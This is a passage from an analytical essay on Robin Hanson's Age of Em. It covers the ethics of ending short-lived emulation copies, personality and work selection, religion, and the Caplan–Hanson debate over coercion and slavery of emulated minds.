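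Parfit's Branch-Line case closely resembles a spur's situation. A machine scans a man on Earth and builds an exact replica of him on Mars. It leaves the original alive but damages his heart, so he will die within a few days. He can talk to the replica, who will take over his life. Parfit argues that this is about as good for the man as ordinary survival. He thinks that psychological continuity and connectedness, which he calls "Relation R", are what matter, rather than identity itself. Relation R includes links of memory, intention and character, and it can hold to a greater or lesser degree. A spur near the end of its task is like the man on Earth, except that it has spent only an hour apart from the copy that will carry on.

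Parfit also discussed a real version of Hanson's party, a sleeping pill that can make someone forget the half hour before falling asleep. He wrote that during this half hour, his relation to himself tomorrow is in some respects like a relation to another person. He did not conclude that the half hour was unimportant.

Readers of Overcoming Bias argued over a step-by-step version of the comparison. Perfectly erasing the last hour of someone's memories has the same result as deleting the person and restarting them from an hour-old backup. Deleting and restarting them leaves the same mind running as making a copy at the start of the hour and deleting one of the two at the end. If erasing the memories isn't killing, it is hard to say which step is. One reader replied that two copies can experience different things at the same time, so someone could shoot one without the other noticing, leaving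 one fewer living being. The partygoer goes to bed and wakes up, whereas the spur's experiences don't continue. Parfit's view implies that this difference matters little, but it is decisive for anyone who thinks death is bad because a particular stream of experience stops.

Some people defend deleting copies by saying that they are replaceable. Exolymph (2016) quotes the view that murder destroys something nobody can recover, so deleting five of ten copies of an AI program is "at most like assault". It then tests this view with the case of ten copies of a human. Replaceability explains why others would lose little when a copy ended, but it doesn't show that the copy itself would lose little.

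McMahan writes in *Death, Killing, and War* that philosophers broadly agree that death is bad for people to the extent that it deprives them of a good future. On this view, a spur loses only an hour of memories if the main copy's future also counts as its own, but otherwise it loses any life it could have had after the task. McMahan also argues that the badness of death for the victim can't adequately explain why killing is wrong. Most people would think it very wrong to kill a patient with only a week to live. Ending a spur might therefore wrong it even if its loss was small.

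In reply to Parfit, Moore and Gottlieb ask why a theory of rational concern should have to cover science-fiction cases if it works for realistic ones. This reply fails for ems, because branching would be part of their ordinary working day. Moore and Gottlieb also quote Peter Godfrey-Smith (2020), who argues that minds depend on a particular physical and biological basis and are much less portable than people suppose. If he is right, the problem lies with emulation itself and not just with spurs. They also quote Elijah Millgram (2025), who observes that people who try to build a self often find that they have to build in the main features of personal identity over time. A spur would have these features from the start, since it inherits a mind that has spent decades planning for its own future, and it would not lose them during an hour-long task.

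A spur might therefore come to want its own survival. One reader of Overcoming Bias suggested that the spur would see the original as an enemy set on destroying whatever made it distinct. The reader compared ending such a spur to manslaughter, because it might be killing without consent. Another reader replied that nobody would volunteer to make spurs unless they were comfortable with what may or may not be death.

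But it is unclear how much that earlier agreement justifies. If the spur is the same person as the em who agreed, it made the promise itself, but on Hanson's account nobody is dying, so the promise was hardly needed. If the spur is a new person, someone else made the promise, and people can't normally consent to another person's death. Even people who volunteer for a dangerous medical experiment can usually change their minds.

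The original could ask the spur whether it is willing to end. One reader said that this would take about ten seconds, and that anyone who refused to do it must be afraid of the answer. Asking protects the spur only if it is allowed to say no, but a spur that said no could retire cheaply at a very slow speed. Hanson told Fitch that people object much less when he describes spurs as retiring, although he thinks ems would resent slow speeds as a sign of failure. Employers could therefore ask every spur, retire the ones that refused to end, and keep most of the savings if refusals were rare. However, nothing would force employers to ask in the lightly regulated markets that Hanson assumes.

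## Personality, work, love and religion under competition

Hanson thinks the people whose copies fill the em world would be about as elite as billionaires, heads of state and Olympic gold medalists are today. His typical em is subjectively 50 or older and works perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. It is conscientious, agreeable, calm, outgoing, married and religious, and it gets up early. He bases most of these traits on studies of which workers are most productive now.

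The estimate that ems will typically be 50 or older is based on when people do their best work. An employer who can copy an em at any point in its career will copy it near its peak, so most working ems will be close to that age. But the peak depends on the job. According to figures from the book quoted by Slate Star Codex, painters who experiment their way to a result peak at about 46 to 52, while those who start from a concept peak at about 24 to 34. The estimate therefore assumes that most em jobs reward long experience.

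Hanson also expects ems to have the temperament of older people, who lie less, commit fewer crimes, trust others more and prefer peace to excitement. That follows if experience mellows people. But if bodily aging does, an em scanned from a child could reach a subjective age of 50 without mellowing. Hanson expects the later scans to be of young humans, so this could affect many clans.

### How far selection would shift personality

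Psychologists usually describe personality by five traits: conscientiousness, agreeableness, extraversion, openness to experience, and neuroticism, which is a tendency to worry and get upset. *Big five personality traits and performance* (2021) pools 54 meta-analyses covering about 555,000 people. Conscientiousness correlates with job performance at 0.20, extraversion at 0.14 and neuroticism at −0.15. Agreeableness correlates at 0.10 with performance at school and work combined. All four correlations are in the direction Hanson forecasts, but they are small.

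The following calculation is not Hanson's, but it gives a sense of scale. Suppose that productivity and some trait both follow a bell curve and correlate at 0.2. The most productive 1,000 of 8 billion people would average about 5.3 standard deviations above the mean in productivity. Their average on the trait would be

0.2 × 5.3 ≈ 1.1 standard deviations above the mean

Even extreme selection for output would leave a wide mix of temperaments. The average winner would be at about the 86th percentile for conscientiousness, but about one winner in seven would be less conscientious than the average person today. For agreeableness, with a correlation of 0.1, the average would shift by only half a standard deviation, and about three in ten winners would be less agreeable than the average person today.

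The bell curve may not hold so far from the average, and correlations from ordinary jobs may not carry over to em jobs. *Personality and job performance* (Pletzer and Abrahams, 2025) also finds that conscientiousness is the strongest predictor, but stresses that a trait's effect depends on the situation. According to EHS Today's *Personality Traits Can Predict Job Performance* (2021), conscientiousness predicts performance less well in jobs that demand a lot of thinking, the kind Hanson expects many ems to have.

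Evidence on pay is mixed too. Among men in the long-running Terman study, a man of average extraversion earned about 15% more over his lifetime than a similar man in the bottom fifth, and conscientiousness made as large a difference (University of Copenhagen, 2018). But agreeable people earn less over their lifetimes, according to the University of Michigan's *Conscientious people earn more and save more for retirement*. This may be because they are worse at bargaining, which would matter little to ems whose pay barely covers their hardware.

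Hours of work affect the cost of labor directly, so selection on them would be much stronger. An em who works 12 hours a day needs a third less hardware for each hour of work than one who works eight, and at near-subsistence wages the eight-hour em could not take a large enough pay cut to compete. Nearly all successful clans would therefore work long hours, even if they differed greatly in temperament. In *Caplan on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, Hanson notes that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, which is comparable to six 12-hour days, or 72 hours.

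### Love and leisure

Ems don't need sex to reproduce, and sex takes time and attention away from work. Hanson therefore considers mind tweaks that would reduce sexual desire, much as castration does, perhaps with a switch to turn it back on. But eunuchs in past societies often wanted to marry, and many had active sex lives. He assumes that ems keep a reduced but real desire for sex and lasting relationships, partly because a world without either would be harder to analyze.

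An em looking for a partner would have good looks, an impressive career and its clan's records of which matches work. Alexander imagines an em who looks up how often members of another clan accept dates from members of his own, and finds a rate of 87.35%.

Some ems would also agree in advance to let anyone copy and run them as partners. Hanson calls them "open-source lovers" and expects them to set a minimum standard for other relationships. He estimates that a minute with an equal partner should be worth at least about half as much as a minute with the best open-source lover. This is presumably because an em who runs an open-source lover has to rent hardware for two minds, so the same money buys half as much time together. If an equal partner is worth less than half as much per minute, the em does better to pay for the copy.

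Employers might want more work from one sex than from the other. For example, they might want three hours from women for every two from men. Equal numbers of men and women could supply this if the women ran 1.5 times as fast or made more spurs. Everyone could still pair off, but partners who ran at different speeds would have to switch to the same speed to spend an evening together.

Hanson expects leisure to be short but lavish, and usually to run at a faster speed than work. Ems might travel by swapping places with another copy of themselves, or visit a community that runs at a different speed. Their stories would contain less death and fast action than ours.

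In a post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson compared weekdays with weekends in a 2010 American time-use survey to see which activities long work hours displace. On weekdays people spent about half as long socializing (33 minutes against 64) and less than a third as long on religion (5 minutes against 19), but watched only about a fifth less television. Religious services tend to fall on weekends, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of work. Still, it fits poorly with a forecast that ems will be both busier and more religious.

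### Religion and ritual

Hanson's argument that ems would be religious begins with ritual. *rituali e religione* (broncobilli, 2016) collects passages from the book in which he argues that people who sing, march or pray in time with each other can see that they share feelings. Rich societies have let many rituals lapse because wealth encourages people to stand out, and because explicit class distinctions and strong family clans have gone out of favor. Ems would be poor, with clear classes and very strong clans, so he expects rituals to return, perhaps including more group singing.

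Religion also binds groups together, since a member who follows arbitrary rules shows commitment. Hanson adds that religious people today are happier, healthier and more productive, and that faith tends to strengthen with age. Several of the benefits he lists, such as longer lives, less smoking and more children, would matter little to an em. The link with productivity would still matter, but unless it is much stronger than the link with conscientiousness, selection would make ems only somewhat more religious. He also notes that religious regions are less innovative today. He thinks innovation would matter less to ems than to us, but if it matters enough, ems would be less religious.

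Existing faiths have survived thousands of years of change, and Hanson expects most of them to adapt. Christians would have to decide whether copies share each other's sins, and whether an em sins by making a spur that goes on to sin, especially if the em could have foreseen it. They would also need a doctrine on the deaths of copies. A church that counted the end of a spur as a death would have to condemn what most of its working members arranged every day. Members who obeyed would lose their jobs to ems willing to make spurs, so competition would favor churches with a more permissive doctrine.

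### The return to farmer values

Hanson explains much of this with a theory of history. Foragers shared food, moved around, decided by consensus and had plenty of leisure. Farming required hard work, order, hierarchy and obedience, and it took strong social pressure to make people live that way. As industry made people rich, the pressure weakened and they drifted back toward forager values. Ems would be poor, as farmers were, so Hanson expects them to honor work, order, rank and religion, and to care less about sharing, travel and variety. He expects their attitudes to sex to stay closer to foragers' attitudes, since sex would no longer produce children.

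Caplan objected on Econlib that income and conservatism are almost uncorrelated. Rich people and rich societies are more liberal on social questions but more conservative on economic ones. Hanson replied that he had cited studies of whole nations, where wealth and culture correlate strongly, and had explained what he meant by conservatism.

Both can be right, because a pattern among nations need not hold among individuals within one. National comparisons are closer to Hanson's case, since nearly all ems would be poor together. But poor ems would not suffer hunger or disease. If wealth makes people more liberal by making them feel safe, ems might keep the values of the rich societies their originals came from. If wealth does this by freeing people from constant work, the farmer values should return.

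### Minds with nothing but work

Alexander thinks competition would do much more than turn ems into hard-working, churchgoing couples. He expects many mind tweaks to work like psychiatric drugs, but to target only the relevant part of the brain and have no body to harm. Researchers could test them on thousands of copies and reload any that were damaged. He notes that a high enough dose of a common antidepressant can already suppress sexual desire, and expects ems to lose theirs almost as soon as the era begins. He expects permanent stimulants to follow, with higher doses for ems who start daydreaming about philosophy at work.

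Alexander worries most about a boss who controls the switch to a worker's reward center. Such a worker might never think, or want to think, about anything but the task. He considers this more abject than slavery, and he sees little difference between a world of such ems and an automated economy that keeps growing for nobody's benefit.

Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that this underrates how much ordinary human habits contribute to output. Breaks seem to help however motivated the worker is, and a wandering mind notices hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who attend only to their immediate task often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, and love and sex help people build them. These capacities persisted through evolution because they helped people compete, so he expects employers to adapt them rather than discard them. Alexander himself has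 a demanding job as a psychiatrist and also writes long essays, and Hanson doubted that drugs to suppress his desires and mind-wandering would make him more productive overall. Hanson offered no assurances about the long term and did not address the reward switch.

Hanson's reply works best for ems with long careers, but in his forecast spurs do most of the work. A spur that lasts an hour needs no break, will never use an idea that only becomes useful next month, and has little time for office politics. An employer could leave the main copy alone and give the stimulant to each spur as it starts. Developers would have a large incentive to create such tweaks. One reader of Hanson's post pointed out that an em needing 10% less computing power for the same work could take over an industry, even if it paid 5% of its wages to the researchers who had modified it.

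Employers could settle most of this by running tweaked and untweaked copies of the same em side by side, first on one-hour tasks and then through a subjective year of complex work, and comparing their total output. If the tweak helped over an hour but hurt over a year, Alexander would be right about spurs and Hanson would be right about the ems who make them. Today, long trials of stimulants in healthy professionals would be a useful substitute if they measured the value of a year's work as well as concentration.

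Even a clear result would not show what the work felt like. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether the most efficient work would be enjoyable. Hanson is optimistic, because productive people today tend to be happier. But employers would select for output, and an em that felt wretched whenever it stopped working might work as hard as one that loved the job. A reward switch could make work blissful at almost no cost, but an employer would have no reason to provide more bliss than the job required.

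### Terror and slavery

Caplan (2016) expects owners to rely on docility and fear. In his scenario, most humans feel little sympathy for ems, so the law does not protect them. The humans who make the first ems choose whom to copy and the conditions the copies wake up in. They pick docile people, run a few dozen copies under life-or-death incentives to find out what they can do, and then threaten to torture any other copy that does less. As the em economy grows, kindness becomes more expensive, and docile ems are unlikely to rebel.

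Hanson replied in *Caplan Debate Status*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that the first scans would destroy the brain. The first people scanned would therefore be volunteers who expected decent treatment, unless someone killed them to scan them. That expectation protects ems only as long as others honor it. In *The Future of Slavery*, on the same blog, Hanson concedes that attitudes could change, and that a single enslaved em could supply the copies for a whole slave sector.

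Hanson therefore relies more on his claim that threats work only for routine labor. *Oarsman Pay Parable*, on Overcoming Bias, describes a boss who can watch each rower and whip the ones who slack. A boss who sees only when the ship arrives can't tell laziness from bad weather, so harsh punishment achieves much less. An owner could learn an em's general ability from earlier copies, but not what the em noticed on the job that morning. The more a job depends on such knowledge, the more the owner has to reward workers for using it, and the more ways resentful workers have to do hidden damage. He thinks this is why artisan and household slaves were treated better than field slaves.

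Human owners would struggle to supervise ems. Peter McCluskey, commenting on Caplan's post, calculated that if an owner checked on ordinary ems once a day, the ems would experience three or four years between checks. Em managers would have to supervise them instead, and he expects those managers to sympathize with em workers as human managers do with human ones. Caplan confirms in *Robin's Turing Test*, on Bet On It, that he regards sympathy as a major restraint on how people treat each other.

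Hanson's other argument is that low wages leave slavery little profit. An owner's gain over hiring a free em is roughly

(free wage − upkeep) + extra output from coercion − cost of guarding

A reader of Overcoming Bias considered ems who earn 0.1% more than subsistence. Guards that cost 0.1% of an em's upkeep would cancel the owner's savings on wages. But Hanson allows wages of up to about four times the cost of hardware and utilities, so some owners could save much more. Low wages also reduce only these savings, while Caplan's claim is about the extra output owners could get through terror. If terror raised output by 10%, slavery could be profitable even when free workers earned almost nothing.

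Caplan's main evidence is still Stalin's nuclear scientists. Hanson answered that Soviet and Nazi slaves were not known for high productivity. Caplan replied that their output was low because the camps existed mainly to crush enemies. The American bomb program is a better comparison. Its scientists could resign, and they finished in about three years. The Soviet scientists took about four, with the help of stolen American designs. The two countries differed in too many other ways for the comparison to show that terror slowed the work, but it gives no sign that terror sped the work up.

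The historical evidence supports Hanson less than he suggests. He puts slaves at about 10% of the population in both the Roman Empire and the American South, but in the 1860 census they made up about a third of the population of the slave states. Hansen (2016) quotes the passage containing Hanson's estimate in *Robin Hanson on Slavery*, a post arguing that parts of Hanson's review are wrong or open to challenge.

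Much of the book depends on whether employers would want docile ems. On Econlib, Caplan called talk of ems' love lives and religion "silly" because he thinks people would copy robot-like humans. He checked claims from five random pages and judged the book 80% wrong. Hanson's own count, in *Caplan Audits Age of Em* on Overcoming Bias, was 12 disagreements out of 19 usable claims, and he attributed half of the disagreements to Caplan's view of ems as robot-like. Hanson knows of no research in which robot-like workers are the most productive. He notes that docility goes with neuroticism and low openness as well as with agreeableness, and the meta-analysis links neuroticism and low openness to worse performance. Slave buyers in the American South did pay more for a guarantee that a slave would not run away, but this doesn't show that they wanted slaves without personalities.

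To settle the dispute, researchers would need to compare skilled people doing the same complex work with and without the freedom to quit, and with and without threats. No one could ethically run that experiment, so the best evidence would come from matched historical cases, such as engineers who worked both inside and outside prison laboratories. It would also help to know how uniform em jobs would be, because an owner with a thousand spurs doing the same task could compare their results and punish the slowest, which is close to watching each rower. Threats of pain would still work on a spur that was about to end anyway, though threats of death would mean little to it.
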